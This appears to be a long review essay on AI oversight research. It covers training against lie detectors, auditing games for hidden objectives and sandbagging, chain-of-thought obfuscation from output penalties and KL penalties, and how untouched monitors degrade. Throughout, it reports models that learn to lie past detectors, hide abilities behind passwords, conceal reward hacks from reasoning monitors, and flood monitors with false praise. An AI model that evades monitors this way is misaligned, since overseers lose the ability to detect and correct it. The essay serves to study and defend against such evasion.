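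When trained with GRPO, the model became honest if the detector was accurate enough. But when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the lies in the training data, the share of deceptive replies jumped to over 85 per cent, and nearly all of these got past the detector. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25 per cent at realistic levels of accuracy.

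If every lie had the same probability p of being caught, a lie would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points on average, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever p is above one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be good enough, so it seems odd at first that lying scored higher than telling the truth against a detector that caught two thirds of them.

The calculation fails because the chance of detection varies from lie to lie. Cundy and Gleave found that their detector relied to some extent on how a reply was worded. A model that tries several replies to every prompt gets direct feedback on which ones score highly, and can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. Wong and colleagues found the same with reward hacking, where random errors in a monitor did little harm compared with systematic ones. Under DPO, the model had only one pair of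 replies per prompt to learn from. It mostly learned how often raters preferred lies overall, and largely failed to learn which lies the detector would miss.

In one GRPO run, the detector caught 57 per cent of lies in the training data, and 93 per cent of the finished model's replies were lies. Almost all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught those, though with more false positives. The model had evaded the detector without fully degrading it. The distribution of scores would have given a developer reason to worry, even though the number of flags suggested an honest model. The scores were less useful in a DPO run where 15 per cent of the replies were lies. The lies had raised scores there too, but so many replies were truthful that a lower threshold would have produced a large number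 of false positives.

The detector always read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so obfuscated activations of the kind described in *The Obfuscation Atlas* could not affect the results. The study therefore doesn't show how well a detector attached to the model in training would have worked.

The KL penalty also shifted the boundary between honesty and evasion. GRPO maximises

reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

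where the reference model is the version from which reinforcement learning started, and β sets the size of the charge. An undetected lie is worth 1 point more than the truth, so learning to tell such lies pays only if it adds less than 1/β to the divergence. That limit is 10 when β is 0.1, the study's default, and 1,000 when β is 0.001. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, around 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At β = 0.001 the replies had also shrunk to a single stock template, which a human reader would have noticed quickly. With a detector that caught about 91 per cent, β made much less difference.

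These two detectors were the same probe with different thresholds. The weaker setting wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 truthful replies, and the stronger one 1 in 100. A company that wants to save its reviewers' time would naturally choose the weaker setting, which raises fewer false alarms, but in this experiment that choice moved training from the safer side of the boundary to the dangerous side.

Cundy and Gleave expect the 70 per cent figure to vary with the data, and they found more deception at the same detector accuracy when they gave GRPO a better-informed scoring model. They also expect more capable models to learn from fewer missed lies, which would raise the accuracy a developer needs, and they note that developers train modern reasoning models with increasingly low values of β. But probes tend to become more accurate as models grow. They advise developers to use detectors that catch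 more than 90 per cent of lies, keep the model close to an honest reference, prefer methods like DPO that involve less exploration, and hold out additional monitors that can reveal whether the model has adapted. Preferring DPO has a drawback, since earlier comparisons generally find that models learn better from their own attempts.

### Auditing games

In all these experiments, the people who checked for misbehaviour knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another team has to find it without knowing what it is.

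In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its reward and conceal that this was its objective. Three of four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and every team knew it was looking for something hidden.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditing game harder by including benign models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that the red team had trained to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd, harmless habits, such as switching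 languages, to confuse the auditors. The password provided the ground truth, because a model whose score rose by at least 10 percentage points with the password had the ability and was hiding it.

The blue team, acting as auditors, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, and then another 80 in which they could also train the models. They stated how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging:

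| Model | Truth | Estimate before training access | Estimate after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before they had training access and two afterwards. Their estimates probably overstate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent for a benign one. Even so, at the end of the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model that would be safe to deploy. They suspected Oak most strongly of sandbagging on a reasoning test, but it was not sandbagging on that test.

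The game is a fair test of a held-out monitor because the red team could train its models against methods that read only the outputs, but not against detectors that read activations. In the first phase, only the activations pointed clearly to Cedar. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and prompts designed to bring out hidden ability raised its scores less than a benign model's. The deception probes gave high scores on Cedar across many tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the probes' scores were lower when they supplied the password.

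The evidence from the held-out probes about Cedar was correct, but the blue team still approved the model because the probes had misled them elsewhere. The probes fired on harmless verbal habits that the red team had given Baobab and Oak. Maple also looked suspicious, because the blue team had calibrated the scores on too few ordinary conversations. The final-layer probe did not work at all on Oak. The blue team discovered this when they asked Oak to underperform and the scores did not rise. They had validated their probes with this check and on held-out examples, but remained largely unsure that the probes were detecting deception rather than something else.

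Reading transcripts had worked better in a trial game, where the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models from its transcripts and accused no benign ones. In the main game, the blue team suspected even Yew, a copy of a small model they already trusted, padded to look larger. They expected it to be more capable than it was and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

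Training was the most useful method. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem, then measured how much its score rose on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points on its one affected task, a set of hacking challenges, but the blue team ran out of time. Benign models also improved in some cases. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted small model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A jump in score therefore shows that a model can do better than it did, but not that it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a trained-in password may reveal their abilities more easily than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

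Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed and so gives more reliable detection rates than one game with five models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and hard-coding test cases. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all, and trained every one not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

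The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model. The best tools sampled text from the model in unusual ways, with a helper model to write varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when the agent could have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, to 53.2 per cent when it could have the model write the user's side of a conversation, and to 51.6 per cent when it could supply the opening words of the model's answers. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. One that adjusted the activations to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3 per cent, because the model then tended to admit to faults it did not have, which misled the agent.

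How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. To discourage confessions, the researchers trained the models to imitate replies that gave nothing away. In a stronger version of this training, they also penalised replies in which a model confessed. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, and 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

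The tools that read or altered activations followed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they did 3.5 points worse than plain conversation. The penalty applied only to what the models said, yet tools that look inside the models were less useful on those with the stronger training. This is only suggestive, because the figures measure how well an agent used the tools, not how much information the activations still contained.

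The agent often failed to use evidence it had. In models that hard-coded test cases, a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The blue team had a similar experience with Cedar, and both cases suggest that a monitor is less useful to an auditor than its accuracy in isolation implies.

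The benchmark also has some leakage, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the reported results. All 12 had the weaker training against confession. One of the two main examples of success comes from this group, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The feature tool raised the agent's success on it from 1 run in 16 to 8. The behaviour in the other example played no part in development, so it is a cleaner test. That model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Plain conversation rarely exposed this and no activation tool helped, but when the agent had the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

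### Where the truth came from

Each of these results depends on an answer the experimenters already had. Baker and colleagues could look for edited test files because they had chosen a hack that leaves them behind. Cundy and Gleave wrote the facts into each prompt, so GPT-4o only had to check the reply against them. Taylor and colleagues had a password that restored the hidden ability.

If a new frontier model's score jumps after a little extra training, the developer usually has no password, or anything equivalent, to settle whether the model was sandbagging or has just learned something. The benchmark credits the agent if one of its ten guesses is right, but a developer given ten guesses about a real model would have to work out which of them, if any, was true.

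## How training on outputs changes reasoning that was never graded

The simplest way to keep a monitor held out is to grade only the model's outputs and have the monitor read the ungraded chain of thought. Baker and colleagues advised developers against putting strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, even when avoiding it lowers performance. This approach depends on ungraded reasoning staying informative. The experiments by Drori and colleagues mentioned earlier show that this can fail, because penalising the output can also change the reasoning, an effect they call feedback spillover.

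### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Suppose the model that hard-codes prime sums also writes a short explanation of its program for the user. During training, it earns 1 point if the program passes the tests and loses 1 point if it admits in the explanation that it copied the expected answers. The developer does not grade the model's reasoning.

The same weights produce the reasoning and the explanation, so an adjustment that makes an admission less likely in the explanation can also make it less likely in the reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover. A commenter on the team's earlier research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, expected the effect to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between the two, and suspected that the small model in those experiments did not distinguish them sharply.

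The other route, conditional spillover, arises because the model conditions its explanation on the reasoning it has already written. If the model admits the copying in 80 per cent of explanations when its reasoning mentions it, and in 10 per cent when its reasoning doesn't, then reasoning that mentions the copying earns an average of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points and reasoning that omits it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training therefore favours reasoning that omits the copying.

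The update rule of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, shows where this happens. Leaving out the learning rate, one attempt changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = (r_task + r_pen) × (g_CoT + g_out)

Here r_task is the reward for completing the task and r_pen is the penalty on the output, which is zero or negative. The term g_CoT, or ∇θ log pθ(CoT | prompt), is the direction in which to move the weights to make this chain of thought more likely. The term g_out, or ∇θ log pθ(output | prompt, CoT), does the same for this output, given the reasoning before it. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

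- r_task × g_CoT reinforces reasoning that came before success at the task.
- r_task × g_out reinforces successful outputs.
- r_pen × g_out makes penalised outputs less likely, as the developer intended. But it moves weights that also produce the reasoning, so it can cause parametric spillover.
- r_pen × g_CoT makes any reasoning that came before a penalised output less likely. This is conditional spillover.

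Conditional spillover is weaker when the model needs the reasoning. If silent reasoning produced programs that passed only 20 per cent of the time, it would earn 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points on average. Open reasoning would earn 0.2, so training would favour it.

### What happened in three tasks

The summary of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes three tasks and reports each result as an average over ten runs. In each task, the reward combined a score for the right answer with a penalty on the output. The researchers also applied the penalty's test to the chain of thought, but never used the result in training.

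In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomised the answer, so the only reliable way to get it was to read it from the script. In some runs they penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier", their name for the script, and in others they penalised outputs that a language-model judge took to be about reading the script's code. The model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading the script. In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random but appeared in a hint, such as a remark from a professor. When the researchers penalised mentions of the hint in the output, the model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. A correct answer in either task is near-certain proof that the model took the shortcut, so the fall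 in detection must be due to concealment.

The remaining task is weaker evidence. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalised outputs that contained the derivative in fully expanded form. The expanded form disappeared from the reasoning too. A reader objected that the unwanted behaviour was writing the expanded form, so a model that no longer writes it has stopped the behaviour. One of the researchers agreed that this "is not an example of obfuscation". The result still shows that penalising outputs can change how a model reasons.

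*Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* gives figures for an earlier version of the script task with Qwen3-4B. After 10,000 training attempts, the model passed 93.8 per cent of attempts without a penalty and 82.6 per cent when the judge penalised its outputs. More training may narrow that gap, since the pass rate with the penalty reached 87 per cent in a single run of 40,000 attempts, while the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05. Early in training, the model noted in its chain of thought that the script gave the answer as 7. Later it worked through the puzzle again without mentioning the script. In many outputs, the model claimed that it could not read the code, in the same turn in which it read it.

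Penalising the single phrase "ground truth" had a less worrying effect. The model's reasoning dropped the phrase but still referred to the answer the verifier expected, which any competent monitor would understand. Commenters also pointed out that leaving something out is much easier than steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. If a model has to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, it can't simply omit the plan. None of these experiments showed a model encoding reasoning it needed.

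When asked how hard the effect was to find, the researchers said that both phrase penalties produced it on the first attempt and that the judge needed only a few prompt changes. In the later tasks, detection in the reasoning fell whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose. So spillover seems easy to produce in small models on tasks that need little reasoning. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models are still generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

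### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

Each route has a proposed remedy. "Mind and face", an idea from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the two don't share weights. Reward targeting removes the term r_pen × g_CoT from the update, so the penalty acts only on the output text.

| Method | Reward that trains the reasoning | Spillover still possible |
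|---|---|---|
| Output penalty alone | Task and penalty | Parametric and conditional |
| Reward targeting | Task only | Parametric |
| Mind and face | Task and penalty | Conditional |
| Both remedies | Task only | Neither |

Using both remedies removed all spillover in the script task and kept the reward high. In the polynomial task, they restored most of the expanded derivatives at the same reward. In the hint task, either remedy alone preserved the monitor's ability to detect the hint but lowered the reward, and with both the reward was close to zero. The abstract of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* claims a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning a gain in monitorability or performance with no loss in the other, but this is true of only two of the three tasks.

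Mind and face also takes more computation to run, at most twice as much by the researchers' estimate. Their early runs, which they had not tried to make efficient, took 30 per cent longer. Using a smaller model for the face might reduce the extra computation.

Reward targeting has a further drawback that these tasks could not reveal, because they penalised a model for mentioning a shortcut and not for taking it. Suppose the developer penalises the hard-coded program itself. The term that reward targeting deletes would then have helped by making plans to copy the answers less likely. Without it, the reasoning still contains plans for whatever passes the tests, and the face has to write an honest program from a plan to copy the answers. A monitor could still read the plan, but the developer would have given up one way of changing it.

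### Obfuscation on tasks outside training

A developer might try to avoid spillover by reading the model's reasoning on new tasks that never carried a penalty. Another group of researchers tested this in 2026 with four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with leaked information that pointed to an answer: a grader's incorrect scores, the user's own belief, a few tests that a faulty function happened to pass, or a benefit to the user from choosing the morally corrupt option. The system prompt told the model to ignore this information, but training rewarded answers that followed it, so the researchers could detect hacking from the answer the model chose.

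The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three of the four sets at a time, holding back each set in turn and using four random seeds. They mixed in 800 ordinary questions. A language model penalised any mention of the hack in the chain of thought in some runs, and only in the summary after it in others. A fifth set, also held back, featured users with dangerous false beliefs about medicine.

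When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models hacked at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The same happened on the held-out set and the medical questions, and also when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical case, the model expressed doubt about basic first aid for burns in its chain of thought, then settled on the essential oils that the user preferred. In other responses, the reasoning was filled with irrelevant remarks or looked like normal work that happened to end at the hacked answer.

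These results show that obfuscation can transfer to new tasks, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, not averages. The leaked information was also inside special tags during training. When the researchers rewrote it as ordinary prose, Qwen3-8B still obfuscated if the held-back set contained faulty functions or leaked scores, but not if it contained users' beliefs. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the one on reasoning, so the experiment can't show which penalty is more harmful.

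None of these hacks required written reasoning. A commenter on *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* described work with McCarthy and colleagues in which the hidden content mattered more. Penalising a small set of names in a puzzle about people's beliefs led a model to use nicknames or filler words instead, even for names that never appeared in training, and the model sometimes relied on these substitutes to solve the puzzle.

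### A penalty for drifting from the original model

Reasoning can also lose information when no penalty targets misbehaviour. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2 per cent of the time. The system prompt described ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them. The only rewards were for passing the tests and a small one for format, and the models learned to cheat.

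In some runs the institute added a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Olmo-3-32b mostly described its cheating in its chain of thought when trained without the penalty, but in all three repeats with it, the model's reasoning consistently failed to match what it did. Qwen-2.5-32b's reasoning was often mismatched even without the penalty, and the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent with it.

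A KL penalty on the whole response includes a charge for the reasoning, because the divergence splits into two parts:

divergence of the response = divergence of the reasoning + average divergence of the output given the reasoning

In expectation, this is the same as giving each token, or piece of text, a small extra reward of

−β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

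The institute set β at 0.02. If training raises the probability of a token that reveals the plan from 0.001 to 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points, far less than the 4 points for a successful hack. But a model that can cheat without writing about it gets the same 4 points and avoids the penalty. The penalty therefore pushes its reasoning towards the original model's innocent style, and no extra reward offsets that push.

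In the institute's runs with mismatched reasoning, divergence on the reasoning was much lower, as this explanation predicts. But when the researchers applied the penalty only to the output, the mismatch rate fell by only about half, so penalizing the reasoning directly can't be the whole cause. In a separate check, when asked to find known exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always do so without any written reasoning, which suggests that current models are capable of cheating without writing about it in their reasoning.

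Taking 0.5 points off for mismatched reasoning made the reasoning match again. But this puts the monitor's verdict into the reward, so the developer no longer has a held-out monitor. The models whose reasoning openly described their hacks also scored worse on other tests of misalignment, so they may have learned more general bad behaviour from the same cheating.

The institute calls the work preliminary. The same three hacks worked on every problem, and a commenter asked whether anyone had checked the language model's judgements of the reasoning against human labels. It is also unclear how many developers train in this way. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* found that many developers of open-weight models do not say how much optimisation pressure they apply to the chain of thought.

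In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty favours honesty, and they reliably obtained honest models with a coefficient of 0.1. This does not necessarily conflict with the institute's result, because their models also faced a penalty from a deception probe, whereas the institute's models faced no penalty for cheating and could hardly ever succeed honestly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also measured whether the program was honest, while the institute measured whether the reasoning matched the program. A KL penalty could well reduce cheating and also make the remaining cheating harder to see in the reasoning, so a lower hacking rate does not show that the chain of thought is still informative.

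Something similar can happen with probes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* attributes the activation shifts that defeat a probe to ordinary drift during reinforcement learning, which occurs whether or not the probe is used to penalise the model.

### Predicting which rewards do damage

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, offer a way to judge rewards before training starts. They divide the total into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a CoT reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward determines what the model has to compute, and the CoT reward determines what it may write. They then sort pairs of rewards into three kinds:

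- **In-conflict:** text that earns a high CoT reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. An example is a penalty for writing about cheating when cheating is what passes the tests. Monitorability should fall.
- **Orthogonal:** some text earns a high CoT reward and also describes the computation accurately. A model rewarded for writing in capitals can still announce its hack in capitals. Monitorability should not change.
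- **Aligned:** text that earns a high CoT reward forces the model into computations that improve its output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation. Monitorability should improve.

The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent to begin with. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks: inserting backdoors into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others. In-conflict rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may explain why obfuscation did not appear in some earlier experiments that applied pressure to the reasoning.

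Classifying a reward requires knowing how the model will earn it. In the prime-number example, a penalty on the words "let's hack" is orthogonal if the model can reliably write an honest program, because its reasoning can describe that program without losing reward. If it succeeds honestly only a third of the time, cheating earns the highest reward, and the penalty is in-conflict. A developer who has not noticed the loophole would misclassify the penalty.

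The framework fits the experiment by Baker and colleagues, where the penalty fell on reasoning about an easy hack that the tests rewarded. It fits spillover less well. Drori and colleagues gave no CoT reward at all, so a transparent chain of thought drew no direct penalty and the pair counts as orthogonal, yet detection fell. The framework could cover this case if the average penalty that follows a piece of reasoning counted as a hidden CoT reward. In the earlier example that hidden reward is −0.8 for open reasoning and −0.1 for silent reasoning, which is in conflict with passing the tests by copying. The UK institute similarly treated its KL penalty as an implicit CoT reward. This approach doesn't work for parametric spillover, which comes from shared weights and not from any reward on the reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues are mainly concerned, though, with computation that has to take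 place in the chain of thought, and copying an answer from a hint does not have to.

Monitorability can also improve without a CoT reward, in the early stages of training with rewards from automatic checks of the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this improvement depends strongly on the training data and does not happen in every case. The framework is therefore most useful as a warning about rewards that a developer knows to be in-conflict. It gives much weaker reassurance when it classes a reward as "orthogonal", so developers still need to measure the reasoning after training.

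### Recovering information that training removed

Length penalties can make reasoning harder to monitor to varying degrees. In Kaufmann and colleagues' coin-flip task, a length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a milder effect when they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. A language-model judge rated how much of the necessary reasoning each chain of thought contained and how readable it was, on a combined scale from 0 to 4. The average on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is expected because training for a task preserves the information the task needs, which may differ from what a monitor needs.

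Their remedy is a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. For each prompt the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a given pair is

(1 / length of output) × ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of that output after each of the chains of thought)

If an output has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and 0.1 on average, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. Vague reasoning that could have come before any of the outputs gives a ratio of 1 and a reward of 0. Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the least informative chains of thought. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that the model can't easily raise its score by inventing a private code. As in reward targeting, each training signal applies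 to only one part of the text, with the information reward applied to the reasoning and the penalty to the output.

On the science questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 per cent of the saving in length. A harder test started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. Judged by hidden tests, it hacked in 86.3 per cent of attempts, and a fixed monitor caught 1.4 per cent of those hacks. After the extra training, it hacked in 26.6 per cent of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of those. False alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Hacks that escaped the monitor therefore fell from about 85 per cent of all attempts to about 17 per cent.

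This method puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which Baker and colleagues advised against. Anwar and colleagues reply that the reward does not use any monitor's verdict, so training does not push the model to evade a particular monitor. They accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning. In their coding test, the monitor still missed about five in eight of the remaining hacks.

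## Measuring how untouched monitors change when a model is trained against one of them

Penalising a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can stop working even if it is never used in the reward. A developer who relies on a held-out monitor therefore has to measure how training affected the monitor's performance. Researchers disagree most sharply about tools that read activations, which some want to use in training and others want to save for testing.

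### The dispute over training on internals

Neel Nanda defends research into training on activations in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for good behaviour. By convention, developers train freely on outputs, avoid training on the chain of thought, and don't bother with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on outputs should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden. Internals may even show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

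Bronson Schoen objects that a developer who trains directly on activations has no earlier stage left to check. He also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He notes that OpenAI had to write a whole paper to make that case for the chain of thought. Companies could then adopt a method that appears to cure reward hacking by penalising an internal signal, without a trustworthy detector to check the result.

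Nanda answers that interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, has many techniques, and some may keep working when others break. One alternative to probes is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He thinks outsiders could easily test whether a method causes obfuscation. But he thinks a critic would also have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose and only broken the test, or that the broken tool had been useful. The chain of thought is plainly useful, but he says nobody has yet shown that internals matter for much beyond detecting misuse, and he trusts no existing lie detector.

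Nanda's optimism applies to frozen probes but not to probes that the developer keeps refitting during training. Refitting lets a probe track changes in the model's representations, so the model can lastingly evade it only by using a representation that no simple probe can read. That could also make other interpretability tools fail. Nanda concedes that refitting would probably make the penalty more effective.

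A commenter objected that if a model has shifted its representations once and a new probe could still read them, another round will most likely cause the same kind of shift, so a developer who accepted the first round should accept the next. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether the representations can be probed at all. Even on the commenter's assumption, small risks add up. If each round had a 2 per cent chance of making the information unreadable, the chance of losing it at some point in 50 rounds would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

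The participants also disagreed about how to use the probe's score in training. A developer can differentiate through the probe to compute exactly how the activations should change to lower the score. Or they can include the score in a reinforcement learning reward, so that the model learns only which attempts scored well. The second method gives the model less information about the probe's weaknesses. But one commenter expected it to do more damage, because a model that learns to evade one probe this way may have learned something that also works on others, while differentiating may break only the probe used in training.

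Another reader of the wider debate suggested training a model against one of several detection methods. Researchers would then measure how much less the model misbehaved and how much worse the other methods became at detecting the remaining misbehaviour.

### Six monitors and one small model

Joey Yudelson reported an experiment of this kind in 2026, from work at Aether Research, an AI safety research group. It used Qwen3-8B and the coding environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where a program only has to pass a public test and the model can easily hard-code the answer. Leaving out a small penalty for length, the reward was

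reward = R_task − λ × P_monitor

R_task is 1 if the program passes the test and 0 otherwise. P_monitor is the monitor's suspicion score, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how heavily that score counts. Many runs used λ = 1. The researchers wanted to see hacking, so they also tried λ = 0.5 and a schedule that raised λ steadily from 0 to 1 during the run.

The weight λ determines how low a hack's suspicion score must be for the hack to earn more than honest work. In runs that stayed honest, the model passed at most about 60 per cent of the time, so honest work earned no more than about 0.6 points on average. A hack that always passes earns 1 − λ × P_monitor, where P_monitor is its suspicion score. To beat 0.6 points, that score must be below 0.4 at λ = 1 or below 0.8 at λ = 0.5, while at λ = 0 any score is enough.

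Four of the six monitors used a language model to give each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled. The weak monitors used Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model, which had an AUROC of 0.9 on example hacks. The strong monitors used DeepSeek-chat, which had an AUROC of 0.99. For each model, one monitor read only the output and the other also read the chain of thought.

The other two monitors were linear probes. The researchers built one from human-written honest and hacked solutions to the same programming problems, and the other, a deception probe, from material outside the task. To get a score, they ran the model's text through a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, added a question about whether it had been reward hacking, and applied the probe to the activations.

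In each run, one monitor supplied the penalty and the other five were not used in the reward. Control runs with no penalty were needed for comparison, since most monitors became slightly less accurate even in those runs, probably because a model that hacks more produces text unlike the text on which the monitors did well.

### Evaded and degraded monitors

A monitor's average suspicion of hacks shows whether the model has evaded it. To find out whether a monitor has degraded, Yudelson used d′ (d-prime), a measure from signal detection theory:

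d′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest programs) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation is the typical spread within each group. A d′ of 0 means that the averages coincide, and a d′ of 2 means that they are two standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares one random hack with one random honest program, and the difference between two scores varies √2 times as much as a single score. A d′ of 0 then gives an AUROC of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76 and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. The measure is useful for good monitors, whose AUROCs all crowd together near 1. The weak monitor's 0.9 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8 and the strong monitor's 0.99 to about 3.3.

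The following invented figures show why evasion and degradation need different responses. Scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. Before training, the developer flags anything that scores above 0.55.

| | Honest average | Hack average | d′ | At the old threshold | At the best new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.75 | 4 | Misses 2% of hacks, flags 2% of honest work | No change needed |
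| Evaded | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4 | Misses 69%, flags almost no honest work | At 0.30: misses 2%, flags 2% |
| Degraded | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 | Misses 2%, flags 84% | At 0.70: misses 31%, flags 31% |

All of the evaded monitor's scores have fallen by the same amount, so lowering its threshold by that amount fully restores its performance. Raising the degraded monitor's threshold makes it flag fewer honest programs, but it also misses more hacks.

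One run, against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output, came close to the degraded case. The model began to declare, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent. The weak monitors' suspicion scores for hacks fell to zero. The strong monitors still rated hacks as suspicious, but they also rated honest programs as more suspicious than before, probably because the model praised those programs in the same way. For the strong monitor that read both reasoning and output, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and both probes ended with a d′ of about 0.

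Although the weak monitors and the probes reached the same d′, the weak monitors classed everything as innocent and the probes classed everything as suspicious. Yudelson suggests the probes may have done this because the model was always thinking about reward hacking. A developer could not have used the probes to pick out the hacks, but a sudden rise in their alarms would have been a reason to read some transcripts, whereas the weak monitor used in the reward gave no warning.

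### Which monitors changed together

When the weak monitor supplied the penalty, the model learned to evade it, and evasion learned against either version carried over well to the other. The model usually wrote long, hard-to-follow explanations, falsely claimed that the hack was fine, or showed confusion, some of it feigned. Evasion also spread mildly to the probes, which became worse at separating hacks from honest work.

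The model hardly ever fooled the strong monitor. When trained against it, the model took up hacking only if the penalty was very low. Most of the other monitors were better at telling hacks from honest programs in these runs than in the control runs, possibly because the model had no need to disguise its hacks when the penalty was so low. The averages leave out runs in which the model never hacked in more than 10 per cent of attempts, so for the strong monitor they cover only the minority of runs in which it hacked more often than that.

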